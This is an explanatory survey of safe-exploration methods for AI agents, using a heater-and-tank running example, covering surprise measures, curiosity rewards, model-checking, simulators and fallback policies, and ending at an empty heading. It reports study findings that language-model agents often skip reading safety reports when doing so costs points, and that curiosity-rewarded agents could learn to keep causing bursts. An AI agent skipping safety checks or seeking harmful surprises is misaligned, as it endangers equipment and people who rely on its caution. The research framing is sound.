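At 5.5 kW, the simple rule for the tank predicts 3.75 bar, and the gauge error has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. If the gauge shows the true pressure of 5.75 bar, the reading is ten standard deviations too high. For a bell-shaped prediction, the surprise of a reading z standard deviations off is z²/2 nats above its minimum. Here that is 50 nats, so under the model this reading is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than one of 3.75 bar.

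Measuring surprise from its lowest possible value makes the figure independent of units. The minimum is −0.7 nats if the agent works in bar and 6.2 if it works in millibar. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason, using a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. With 1,000 spots, each throw has a surprise of 6.9 nats but teaches nothing to someone who already knows the odds. Measured from the minimum, which is also 6.9 nats, the surprise is zero.

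Information gain measures how much a result changes the agent's beliefs. If θ stands for a possible version of how the system works, the gain is

Σ_θ p(θ | x, y) ln [ p(θ | x, y) / p(θ) ].

It can be large when surprise is small, and the reverse. The table compares two agents that both predict 3.75 bar at 5.5 kW. One is certain of the simple rule and allows only for gauge error. The other also allows for model uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 1 bar.

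| Model uncertainty | Chance of a burst, as the agent sees it | Reading | Surprise above minimum | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.75 bar | 50 nats | 0 nats |
| 1 bar | 40% | 5.75 bar | 1.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 1 bar | 40% | 3.75 bar | 0 nats | 1.1 nats |

A reading of 5.75 bar means a burst tank for either agent, but the surprise is 26 times greater for the certain one. That agent also learns nothing, because it attributes the whole error to the gauge. The uncertain agent is barely surprised, since it had considered such a pressure possible. It learns something even when the reading exactly matches its prediction, because it can then rule out other pressures. A large surprise is therefore good evidence that a model was overconfident, but weak evidence of how much damage has been done.

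### Refusing actions with unpredictable results

Before acting, the agent can't know how surprising the result will be, but it can calculate the average:

expected surprise = surprise from noise alone + expected information gain.

The noise would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the system works. The information gain comes from model uncertainty, and is 1.6 nats for the uncertain agent in the table. Limiting total uncertainty would be a poor safeguard, because a noisy gauge would make even the safest powers look unpredictable. Limiting only model uncertainty makes more sense, but it also limits how much the agent can expect to learn. If the limit were zero, the agent could only take actions whose effects it already knew.

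A ceiling on surprise also permits disasters that the agent can predict. Once the agent knows about the vent, it can predict very accurately that 5.5 kW will produce 5.75 bar, so the ceiling no longer rules out that power. The same ceiling would stop the agent from switching on an indicator lamp it had never used, even though the lamp is harmless whatever colour it shows.

As with SafeOpt, safety depends heavily on the length scale that the agent assumes. In the earlier example with one perfect reading at 4 kW, the standard deviation at 5.5 kW is 0.95 bar if the length scale is 1 kW and 0.36 bar if it is 4 kW. A ceiling of 0.5 bar would rule out 5.5 kW under the shorter length scale, but under the longer one it would let the agent try 5.5 kW and burst the tank.

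A limit on plausible harm works better than a ceiling on uncertainty. Suppose the agent requires the predicted pressure plus two standard deviations to stay below 4 bar. If it predicts 3.75 bar at 5.5 kW, it would refuse that setting under either length scale, because the prediction plus two standard deviations is 4.47 bar even with the smaller uncertainty. It would accept the lamp, and it would also refuse 5.5 kW after learning about the vent. But an agent that is certain of the simple rule would still try 5.5 kW.

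### Rewarding surprise

Curiosity methods do the opposite of a ceiling and pay the agent for being surprised. In a method by Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge*, an agent explores without a task while it learns a causal graph and a model of its environment. Its reward at each step is

a × (prediction error)²/2 + b × (improvement in the model),

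where a and b are weights chosen by the designer. The improvement is the fall in the model's average error on test data that it did not train on. It is there because of noise. A faulty sensor produces large errors however long the agent studies it, so an agent paid only for errors might never leave it alone.

This kind of exploration can produce a good model. Yang and colleagues used models learned this way to train controllers for a set of traffic lights. Vehicles averaged 7.2 seconds on the approach lanes with their method, and 10.9 seconds with a curiosity method that used no causal graph.

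However, the reward has no term for harm. With a = 1, the burst at 5.5 kW would give the tank's agent 2 points from its prediction error, while a typical gauge error of 0.2 bar would give it 0.02. The agent could not foresee the first burst. But if it practised on a tank that someone replaced after every accident, it would learn to keep bursting tanks until its model could predict the result.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward for learning but applies it only within a limit on risk. For each policy, the agent finds the highest expected cost under any model that fits its data, and discards the policy if that cost exceeds the limit. Among the remaining policies, it picks the one likely to pass through the situations where its models are most uncertain. After a set number of episodes, it stops exploring for its own sake and pursues its task. Because the agent seeks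 model uncertainty rather than surprise, it soon stops being drawn to a noisy sensor.

With a Gaussian process model, a policy already known to be safe, and assumptions about smoothness, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. It also eventually finds nearly the best policy it can reach through safe steps. As and colleagues tested this version for ten episodes each on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart balancing a pole. It never broke the limits, but a version that relied on the average model and a method that explored with no limit both did. ActSafe's caution left it with a somewhat lower reward than either.

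They also built a version with neural networks for simulated robots that navigate by camera. It broke the safety limits much less than three other methods, though one of them earned slightly more reward. In harder tasks that gave a reward only for success, it did far better than an agent that pursued reward directly, so seeking uncertainty was useful even under a safety limit.

But these agents first had 200,000 steps of practice, less than 5% of the data, in which violations did not count. As and colleagues compare this practice to a supervised trial period, but for a tank it would be the most dangerous period.

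### Checking a plan against several models

The highest cost over every plausible model is usually too hard to compute, so practical versions of ActSafe approximate it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, SBSRL, that checks a finite number of models instead:

1. The agent draws M random models from a Gaussian process.
2. After each episode, it updates the Gaussian process and trims every model to fit within the new margin of error.
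3. It keeps only the policies whose expected cost is below the limit, with some room to spare, in every one of the M models.
4. Among these, it picks the policy with the highest expected reward, provided that the policy passes through at least a certain amount of model uncertainty.

The last step requires a minimum level of uncertainty, whereas a limit on surprise would set a maximum. This minimum makes the agent learn something in every episode. If the policy that looks best for the task is already informative enough, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy meets it, the agent has little left to learn within the limits and stops exploring. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which ignores the task in its first episodes. A designer can also replace the minimum with a maximum, which keeps an agent close to its data while it learns from old records.

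SBSRL protects the tank only if at least one of the M models includes the vent. If one in 1,000 random models does, the agent has a 3% chance of drawing at least one such model when M = 30 and a 95% chance when M = 3,000. Even if the agent draws one, trimming can remove the vent from it. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts 3.75 bar at 5.5 kW with a margin of 0.2 bar. If a model predicts 5.75 bar, the agent would trim that prediction to 3.95 bar, which is below the limit.

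The safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and requires enough models for at least one to be close to the truth. The sufficient number is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where d is the number of variables that describe the system's state and B is a limit on the norm of the unknown function, the same quantity that Fiedler and colleagues found so hard to choose. The term φ is never negative and grows as the required closeness gets stricter. Even with φ = 0, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 270 models when d = 1 and about 200 million when d = 4.

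The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 models. The main experiments also drew random results separately at each time step, a shortcut the theorem doesn't cover. SBSRL still stayed within its limits on the pendulum and the cart, while a version that checked only the average model broke them on both. The guarantee doesn't apply to these runs, but the formula gives a worst-case number of models, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

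The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that drove around tyres to a goal, making 60 decisions a second. The method replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which have no safety theorem. The networks first learned from 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes, of driving by a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the experiment was run three times. On average, the safety penalty stayed within the limit throughout and the driving improved. A version that relied on the average of the networks had collisions with larger penalties.

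The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. The guarantee for the Gaussian process version also covers only the expected cost, so enough good runs can still offset a burst tank. The paper leaves limits that hold at every moment for future work.

### Stopping after a failed prediction

Limits on uncertainty fail when a model is confidently wrong. A stopping rule can catch this by halting the agent after a bad prediction. At 5.5 kW, a surprise of 50 nats would trigger any sensible rule, but the agent would get that reading only as the burst happened, too late to prevent it.

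The rule is much more useful if danger builds up gradually. Suppose the vent added 1 bar for every kilowatt above 4 kW. At 4.5 kW, the pressure would be 3.75 bar instead of the predicted 3.25. The average of four readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, so it would be about five standard deviations above the prediction, and the agent could stop while the tank was still intact.

It needs a separate rule for this because a Gaussian process with fixed parameters doesn't become more uncertain when it predicts badly. Its margin of error depends on where the agent took its readings, not on what they showed. The surprising result at 4.5 kW would shift the predictions nearby but wouldn't widen their margin of error.

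de los Riscos and Corbacho (2024), in *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables*, propose a surprise coefficient that compares a result's surprise with what the model normally expects:

C = |−ln p − H| / √V.

Here p is the probability of the result, H is the average surprise under the model, and V is the variance of that surprise. Their agent treats a large coefficient as a sign that its causal graph lacks a variable. The agent also calculates a coefficient for its overall score. It gives this second coefficient a minus sign if the score was lower than expected, because it looks only for hidden causes that make things worse. It then identifies the surprising observations, adds a hidden variable linked to them and relearns the probabilities.

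They tested this on a simulated robot that had learned to walk to a target it could see. They then blocked its way with a fence whose gaps were 0.5 units wide. The robot could see through the gaps but, at 0.75 units wide, couldn't fit through them. It walked into the fence and was surprised by both its sense of touch and its distance from the target. After it added a hidden variable, it learned to step sideways around the fence. The tank's agent could discover the vent in the same way, and would then know about it for the next tank.

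Halting after every surprise would cause many false alarms. If gauge errors follow a bell curve, the coefficient equals |z² − 1|/√2, where z is the number of standard deviations by which a reading is off. For the burst, it is 70. A common statistical threshold is 1.96, which the coefficient exceeds whenever a reading is more than about 1.94 standard deviations off. Even with a perfect model, this would happen about once in 19 readings. De los Riscos and Corbacho had a similar problem in a more realistic robot simulation, where noisy sensors could cause surprises although no variable was missing. But an agent that looked only at bad results would miss some real faults, such as the tank's gauge sticking at a low reading.

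The agent can reduce false alarms by considering how likely a change was in the first place. Bayes factor surprise, one of the measures that Wang and colleagues discuss, divides the probability of a result under an untrained model by its probability under the current one. Suppose the untrained model assigns equal probability to every pressure from 0 to 10 bar, and the agent initially believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tank has changed. A reading three standard deviations off raises that probability to only about 0.5%, but a reading five standard deviations off raises it to 93%. An agent that halts at 50% would therefore halt only for the larger deviation. Someone still has to choose both the untrained model and the initial belief.

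### When surprise never comes

An agent also needs something to believe after it gives up its model. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models. It abandons them only if it sees a result that all of them ruled out, and then adopts a fallback set of beliefs. In the paper's example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a score of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and the score is −5. His model can't explain the larger cobra population, so he switches to one that includes breeding, and he cancels the bounty.

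The paper's other example is a tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so the tribe never finds out that it is wrong. It could find out by skipping one prayer, but it sees no reason to take that risk. Similarly, an agent that always runs the heater at 3 kW will never be surprised by the vent. This is safe until someone asks for more heat and the agent relies on its model's predictions at 5.5 kW.

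Random results can also keep an agent from abandoning a wrong model. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that thinks one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action the agent settles on, it eventually concludes that the other is better, so it switches back and forth forever. No single result is impossible under its models, so it never abandons them. The tank's agent would have the same trouble if it waited for an impossible reading, because the gauge's errors follow a bell curve, which gives even a reading of 5.75 bar a tiny probability.

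In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent should experiment to find out whether its environment has changed. They imagine an aircraft that loses an engine. An autopilot trained in crosswinds might mistake the failure for strong wind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. A human pilot might gently swing the nose from side to side and notice that the aircraft responds badly. Their agent collects the training environments that most resemble the new one, then searches for actions that make the new one behave differently from all of them. If it finds any, it could hand control to a person.

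These experiments have risks of their own, but the agent can sometimes choose a safe direction. Suppose the tank's pressure at 3 kW is 3.3 bar instead of 2.5. The sun may have added 0.8 bar, or each kilowatt may now add more pressure than before. The agent can find out which by turning the heater down to 1 kW. The pressure would be 2.3 bar if the sun were responsible and about 1.8 bar if the heater's effect had grown. Turning the heater down would not help with the original vent, which has no effect at low power.

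An agent could also allow for surprises that none of its models predict. Halpern and colleagues add this to their theory by giving each action a the value

ξ(a)v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value according to the agent's models),

where ξ(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that the action leads to something it could not have foreseen, and v* is how good or bad it expects such a discovery to be. They use v* to explain why an agent might explore, but a designer could make it strongly negative. Suppose the models value 5.5 kW at 10 and 5 kW at 9. With v* = −1,000 and a 1% chance of the unforeseen at 5.5 kW, the value of that power falls to −0.1, and the agent stays at 5 kW if it considers that power fully understood. But the 1% has to come from somewhere. If the agent sets it to zero because it has never been surprised, it will choose 5.5 kW.

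## Simulating an experiment before running it

An agent can also try an action first in a simulator, which is any model, written or learned, that lets it test actions without touching the real system. A simulated burst does no damage, so the tank's agent can test 5.5 kW repeatedly in the simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models for agents built on language models, distinguishes two uses. The agent can simulate several actions and pick the best, or it can propose one action and use the simulator to screen it. Either way, the agent avoids harm only if the simulator predicts the harmful results correctly.

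### Where simulators come from

People write a hand-built simulator from what they already know, such as the laws of motion or the tank's simple rule, and leave out some details to keep it fast. For example, *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-cluster simulators that ignore competition for shared network bandwidth. These can handle thousands of processors but may underestimate delays.

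A digital twin is a simulator that receives regular measurements from one particular system and adjusts itself to match them. Suppose the measured pressure in the outdoor tank is 3.3 bar at 3 kW instead of the usual 2.5. A digital twin could add 0.8 bar to all its predictions and predict that 5 kW would now burst the tank. But it could not predict the vent's effect, because the vent doesn't change any reading at 5 kW or below.

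A learned model is a program fitted to records of what happened. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, argue that most learned models predict what usually follows an action in the records, not what would follow if someone imposed the action. The two differ when there is an unrecorded confounder. For example, if the outdoor tank's records omit the weather, a model fitted to them would underestimate the heater's effect. An agent avoids this error by learning from settings it chose at random.

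### The circularity problem

A simulator can't predict the effects of a mechanism it doesn't include. The tank's agent needs a simulator because it doesn't know what happens at 5.5 kW, but the simulator can predict the burst only if its builders modeled the vent or its data already reflected it. A simulator that uses the simple rule predicts 3.75 bar, so the experiment appears safe. Varying the simulator's parameters doesn't help much, since a 5% steeper slope would raise the prediction to only 3.89 bar.

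The agent may do better if it draws from several models, some of which have a sticking vent. Suppose it simulates 5.5 kW on 16 models drawn at random. The table shows how likely the agent is to refuse the real experiment under two rules.

| Share of models with the vent | Refuses after any simulated burst | Refuses only if more than 10% of rehearsals burst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 1% |
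| 10% | 81% | 49% |

The agent can't learn the right share from safe experiments, because models with and without this vent make the same predictions up to 5 kW. The share depends entirely on whoever chose the models, and that person must have thought of a vent.

In a related result, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Frontier* that when an agent that plans with a learned model does badly, its observations may not be enough to tell whether the cause is a bad model or bad planning. They constructed a set of possible worlds in which the same loss has different causes, but the agent sees the same things however long it runs. The model can be exactly right about everything the agent has done and wrong only about actions it has never tried.

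They also proved that a model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a decision based on it is sound. A tiny error can make the worse of two nearly equal actions look better, while a large error may not affect the decision at all. In the tank example, an error of 1 bar is harmless at 1 kW, where the true pressure is 1.5 bar, but an error of 0.1 bar could be fatal at a power that brings the pressure to 3.95 bar.

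Zhu and colleagues therefore let the agent follow its model only if

predicted advantage − limit on the model's error − estimation error > 0,

where the advantage is the extra reward over a reference behaviour. If the result isn't positive but the plan still looks promising, the agent checks the model further.

This rule is sound if the limit on the model's error is right, but the agent needs evidence to set that limit. One version requires repeated samples of every action in every state, which for the tank would include 5.5 kW. Another uses past comparisons of the model's predictions with the truth and assumes that the new case resembles those past cases. If they all came from below 5 kW, the simple rule would look excellent.

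### How EMPIRIC adds missing mechanisms

An agent can respond to the circularity problem by adding mechanisms to its simulator as it discovers them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, built a robot agent that does this. It starts with a physics engine, a hand-built simulator that covers motion, gravity and contact but not, for example, glue, wind or boiling water. The agent runs on a language model that can write and execute code. It combines five steps, in whatever order it needs:

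1. It writes the missing mechanism as a program that extends the engine. In one task, for example, two glued blocks may come apart when the robot first lifts them but stay joined on a later try, with no visible difference beforehand. The agent can add a program that counts how long the blocks have touched and joins them once the count passes a threshold.
2. It estimates unknown parameters, such as that threshold, by replaying its recorded actions in the simulator with different values. Values that reproduce the observations better get more weight. If even the best values fit poorly, the agent becomes less certain of all of them, and a very poor fit suggests that a mechanism is missing.
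3. It rehearses a plan 16 times. Each rehearsal uses a different random draw of plausible parameters and of the objects' current state, including hidden quantities such as how far the glue has cured. The share of rehearsals that succeed is the plan's estimated chance of success.
4. If that chance seems high enough, the agent carries out the plan. Otherwise it changes the plan or runs an experiment.
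5. After each action, it checks whether the expected result is more likely true than false. If not, it stops by default and can revise the plan or the program.

The agent looks for experiments on which its draws disagree. For an experiment with a yes-or-no result, the score is

H(average of r) − average of H(r),

where r is the probability of "yes" under one draw and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. If half the draws predict that the glue will hold and the other half predict that it won't, the experiment scores 1 bit. If all of them agree, it scores zero.

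The score doesn't account for the harm an experiment might do. If 2 of 16 draws for the tank had a vent, testing whether the tank bursts at 5.5 kW would score 0.54 bits, while testing at 3 kW would score 0. The agent's written instructions partly make up for this with a rule to prefer experiments that use few resources and don't rule out later choices.

### How EMPIRIC performed

Liang and colleagues tested the agent in five simulated settings: toppling dominoes in a chain, gluing blocks into a bridge, floating a box on balloons, boiling water and steering a ball with fans. Each run had one or two training tasks, which the agent could restart, and a test task, which it could not. A run counted as solved only if the agent completed every task. All versions used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, with five runs per setting.

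| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Given the correct mechanisms and parameters | 25 |
| Given no simulator | 16 |
| Given the physics engine and the scene | 14 |
| Writes its own simulator without the engine | 16 |
| EMPIRIC without the tool for estimating parameters | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without support for handling uncertainty | 21 |

EMPIRIC's lead over the three baselines, which solved 14 to 16 runs, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Many of the baselines' failures came from extrapolating too far. In the domino task, for example, several agents assumed that chains that turn a corner behave like straight ones. They didn't account for angled hits, which can twist the next domino instead of knocking it over.

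The balloon task is the most relevant to safety. The agent releases balloons tied to a box so that the box settles at a given height. It can't reattach a balloon, and any balloon that touches the ceiling bursts. The test requires a combination of balloons that the agent has never seen together, and one bursts if the agent releases them from weakest to strongest.

EMPIRIC solved all five balloon runs, but only two of five without the tool for estimating parameters and three of five without support for handling uncertainty. The balloon burst in all five failures. In one of them, the agent trusted a simulation that left only 15 millimetres of clearance, although the box had previously overshot by more than that. The full version used its earlier prediction errors to reject a release with such a small margin.

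This suggests that tracking uncertainty matters most when an agent can't undo its actions, as Liang and colleagues conclude. But a gap as large as five to two would arise by chance about one time in six if the two versions were equally good. The agent that had only the physics engine and the scene also solved all five balloon runs, in slightly fewer steps than EMPIRIC. It had no built-in support for handling uncertainty, though it could write its own.

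Liang and colleagues also ran EMPIRIC once on a real robot arm with a fan and two dominoes of unknown mass. The agent blew air at each domino for two seconds. The green one stayed upright, while the gray one fell and slid into the target area. The agent used these two trials to write a program in which the wind stays constant while the fan is on and dies away afterwards.

In the test, the fan could not push the green domino far enough to reach its target. The agent placed the gray domino upwind so that it would fall and knock the green one along. The agent predicted that the green domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 centimetres, and it slid 9.9.

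The match is impressive, but it's a single result, and it depended partly on the agent's initial assumption that the green domino weighed at most 0.40 kg. The first gust showed that the domino was not very light but could not show how heavy it was.

Simulation reduced the number of real steps but increased computing time. The median run used 424 simulated rehearsals and took 107 minutes and 162 language model turns, compared with 64 minutes and 115 turns for the agent without a simulator.

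### What EMPIRIC doesn't show about safety

The success rate doesn't count accidents during training. If a balloon burst in a training task, the agent could use one step to restart and still solve the run. In the test tasks, EMPIRIC finished five balloon runs without a burst, but an agent that bursts a balloon in 45% of runs would have a 5% chance of the same result.

Sixteen rehearsals are also too few to reveal rare accidents. A plan with a 5% risk of failure passes all 16 about 44% of the time, even if the simulator is perfect. The estimated risk is too low if the agent has already revised the plan to suit those same 16 draws.

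EMPIRIC doesn't automatically block a plan that fails in simulation, because the language model decides whether the estimated chance of success is high enough. Liang and colleagues did not check how often the real result falls within the range the agent considers plausible. They state that the robot test doesn't show that the system is safe to operate in general.

The circularity problem also remains, because the 16 draws vary the parameters and object states but all use the same program. Liang and colleagues tell the agent in its instructions that "a parameter sweep cannot detect an omitted mechanism", and ask it to compare different programs when its predictions fail. The agent usually adds a mechanism after seeing an effect that its program can't explain. That works well for glue, because two blocks coming apart does no harm. On the tank, the first unexplained effect would be the burst,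 so the check after each action would come too late, as would the stopping rules that rely on surprise.

### Finding out why a plan failed

In *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026) try to work out which part of a plan was at fault when a simulator rejects it. Many systems just draw another plan at random. Their simulated robot carries a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table. A plan consists of five choices: two coordinates for where the robot stands at the counter, two for where it stands at the table, and which arm it uses.

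The robot learns from 1,742 successful attempts in a simpler environment. A program divides the possible plans into regions and records how common each region was among the successes. The robot draws new plans from this record and sends each to a tester. If the tester rejects one, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It examines each of the five choices separately and measures how plausible its value is under the causal model.
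2. It names the least plausible choice as the main cause of the failure.
3. It moves that choice to the most probable region and draws the others to fit.
4. If the corrected plan also fails, it drops the correction and goes back to drawing plans at random.

If all five values are outside the range seen in the successful attempts, the method doesn't suggest a correction, because it has no data to base one on.

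Vasantakumaar and colleagues ran 5,000 tasks with a good planner and 5,000 with one that they had deliberately made worse.

| | Good planner, random retries | Good planner, diagnosis | Degraded planner, random retries | Degraded planner, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 97 | 87 | 4,280 | 2,674 |
| Average time to recover | 24.0 s | 14.1 s | 35.5 s | 16.3 s |
| Most attempts for one task | 3 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
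| Tasks never completed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Diagnosis clearly helped the degraded planner, but the good planner had few failures for it to prevent. The method also gives an operator a readable report of what it changed and why. However, the data contain only successes, so the method can identify an unusual value but not the cause of the failure, which may be a combination of two ordinary values.

These failures happened in simulation, so the figures measure how much testing the method saves, not how many real accidents it prevents. The method also runs only after a rejection. If the tank's tester used the simple rule, it would approve 5.5 kW and there would be no rejection to diagnose.

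### Keeping a fallback ready

An agent can also prepare for errors in its simulator. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy before it starts learning. This policy may come from a simulator or old records. It doesn't have to perform well, but it must be safe under every model the designers consider plausible.

The agent follows its own, more ambitious policy until that becomes too risky. Before each action, it checks whether

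cost so far + worst plausible cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy < budget.

The agent can take an action only if the costs so far, plus those that the action and the fallback to a cautious policy might add, stay within a budget. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Later costs count for less. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6. It can take an action if the action and the fallback together might add 3, but not if they might add 5.

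The agent explores risky behaviour in a learned model instead of the real system. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. It therefore looks for policies that earn more without needing the fallback. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain, so it keeps improving the model.

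Wendl and colleagues proved that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability, and that the agent's average performance approaches the best possible. The proof requires a system that changes smoothly, with known limits on how sharply it can change, and a known limit on the norm, the quantity that Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to choose. If the cautious policy comes from a simulator, the designers must also know how much the simulator can differ from reality.

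The real-world test used a remote-controlled race car on nearly the same task as the SBSRL experiment. The cautious fallback policy came from a hand-built simulator of the car. Over five repetitions, the agent learned to earn about twice as much reward as that policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In simulation, the method also stayed within its limits on all five tasks where the system the agent acted in behaved differently from the one used to prepare the fallback.

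These results are good evidence that a fallback lets an agent learn on real equipment when its simulator is only roughly right. But the limit applies to average cost, and each episode begins with a reset. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work, along with learning without resets.

The obvious fallback is to switch the heater off, but this works only if it happens before the tank bursts. Suppose the designers believe the simple rule is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar. The worst plausible pressure at 5.5 kW is then 3.95 bar, so the agent would go ahead and burst the tank. If they allowed for an error of 0.5 bar, the worst plausible pressure would be 4.25 bar and the agent would refuse. The tank would be safe even though the true error is 2 bar, because the error allowance only has to be large enough to rule out the action that would burst it.

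### Whether agents use simulators well

Even an accurate simulator is useful only if the agent consults it and understands the results. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with nine models that process both text and images. In four kinds of task, including navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and two puzzle games, they let each model try actions in an exact copy of the environment. The table shows how often each model used the copy at least once, and its average success with and without access to it.

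| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

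Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator than without one. Requiring them to use it lowered performance further. Models often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing alternatives.

The results were mixed even where simulation should help most. In one of the games, the player crosses a frozen lake and loses by falling into a hole. Access to the simulator raised GPT-5's success rate from 77% to 89% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 61% to 45%.

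Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images and let them generate short videos of what might happen. GPT-5 never used this tool, and four other models used it for fewer than 1% of questions. Avoiding the tool was more reasonable here, because the videos were sometimes misleading.

These models are old, and the study didn't include Claude or Gemini. Newer models can do much better. In the EMPIRIC experiments, Claude Opus 5 solved all 25 runs when it had the correct mechanisms and parameters. The tasks and instructions were different, so this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model. With only the physics engine, which lacked the mechanisms that mattered, it solved 14 runs, compared with 16 with no simulator.

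Real simulators are usually incomplete, so an agent also has to judge when to disregard them. Hwang and colleagues tested this judgment in 13 recent GPT, Grok and Gemini models. Each model had to choose the best of four designs for a system that serves language models to users. The simulator contained a deliberate flaw, such as ignoring that data transfers share a network connection. The 58 problems came in pairs. The simulator recommended the same design for both problems in a pair, but that design was best for only one of them, so always following the simulator would score 50%.

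GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well with the flawed simulator as with a correct one. Most of the other models came closer to simply following the simulator's advice. GPT-6 Sol, for example, was right 95% of the time when the advice was good but only 37% when it was bad. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 77% and 57%. Asking the models to review their answers helped the strongest ones return to good advice they had wrongly rejected, but it led several others to make new errors.

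Some current models can therefore recognize when a simulator's flaw matters. But in these problems, they could find the flaw by comparing the simulator's code with a description of the real system. The tank's agent has no description that mentions the vent.

Weaker models still need help deciding when to trust a simulator. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks that involve calling software tools. Without a learned simulator to predict results, Llama succeeded 63% of the time on average and Qwen 74%. When they always followed the simulator, both fell to 51%. When they followed it only if the predicted advantage exceeded the estimated error, both reached 92%.

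*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) also reports mixed results for showing an agent selected predictions from a learned model. Compared with having no learned model, this improved performance on simulated science tasks. On household tasks, it made no difference with one prompting method and slightly reduced performance with another.

Learned simulators can also make plans look better than they are. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes agents that planned moves in the board game Diplomacy by using a language model to simulate the other players. The agents' plans succeeded more often in the simulation than in the real game.

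Agents may also skip a check that has a downside. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models the option of reading a safety report before launching a system, a choice similar to deciding whether to simulate an experiment before running it. Claude Opus 4.8 read the report 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four always looked for evidence when doing so carried no penalty and created no further obligations. When looking carried a 60-point penalty, the rates fell to between 18% and 72%.

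Skipping a check that deducts many points can be reasonable. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. If every problem led to a failed launch, a check that deducted 60 points would be worthwhile only when the chance of a problem was above 40%. The models responded strongly to how severe a problem would be, but only weakly to how likely it was. Raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% increased the share of reports they read by at most 21 percentage points.

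## Keeping the action small

A simulator that leaves out the vent wrongly classifies 5.5 kW as safe, as does a safe-region method with the wrong slope. An agent that may be making such an error can still limit the damage by acting gently on the real system. Action magnitude covers how far and how fast an intervention changes the system, how long it lasts, and how much of the system it acts on. Suppose a plant has 20 tanks like the one in the running example. The agent raises one heater from 3 to 3.5 kW over ten minutes and holds it there for an hour.

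| Dimension | In this example | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 kW | Crossing a limit |
| Speed | 0.05 kW per minute | Shocks, and harm that comes before anyone can react |
| Duration | 1 hour | Wear and gradual build-up |
| Share of the system | 1 tank in 20 | The number of tanks lost in an accident |

An action can be small in one dimension and large in another, like adding 0.1 kW to every heater for a year. Unlike reducing the other three dimensions, reducing the share by testing one tank instead of 20 doesn't make that tank less likely to burst, but it limits the loss to one tank even if the agent is completely wrong about the pressure. That limit fails only if the tanks affect each other, for example if one explosion sets off the next. The agent also learns as much about the vent from one burst as from 20.

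An intervention on few variables can still make a large change. In research on finding causal graphs, the size of an intervention usually means the number of variables it sets. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) reviews work that uses this measure. By that measure, setting one heater to 6 kW is as small as an intervention can be, even though it bursts the tank. Adding 0.1 kW to each of 20 heaters running at 3 kW counts as a large intervention, although the effect would be too small to notice. Shifting a variable instead of fixing its value doesn't guarantee a small change either, since the shift can be 3 kW.

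### The price of small steps

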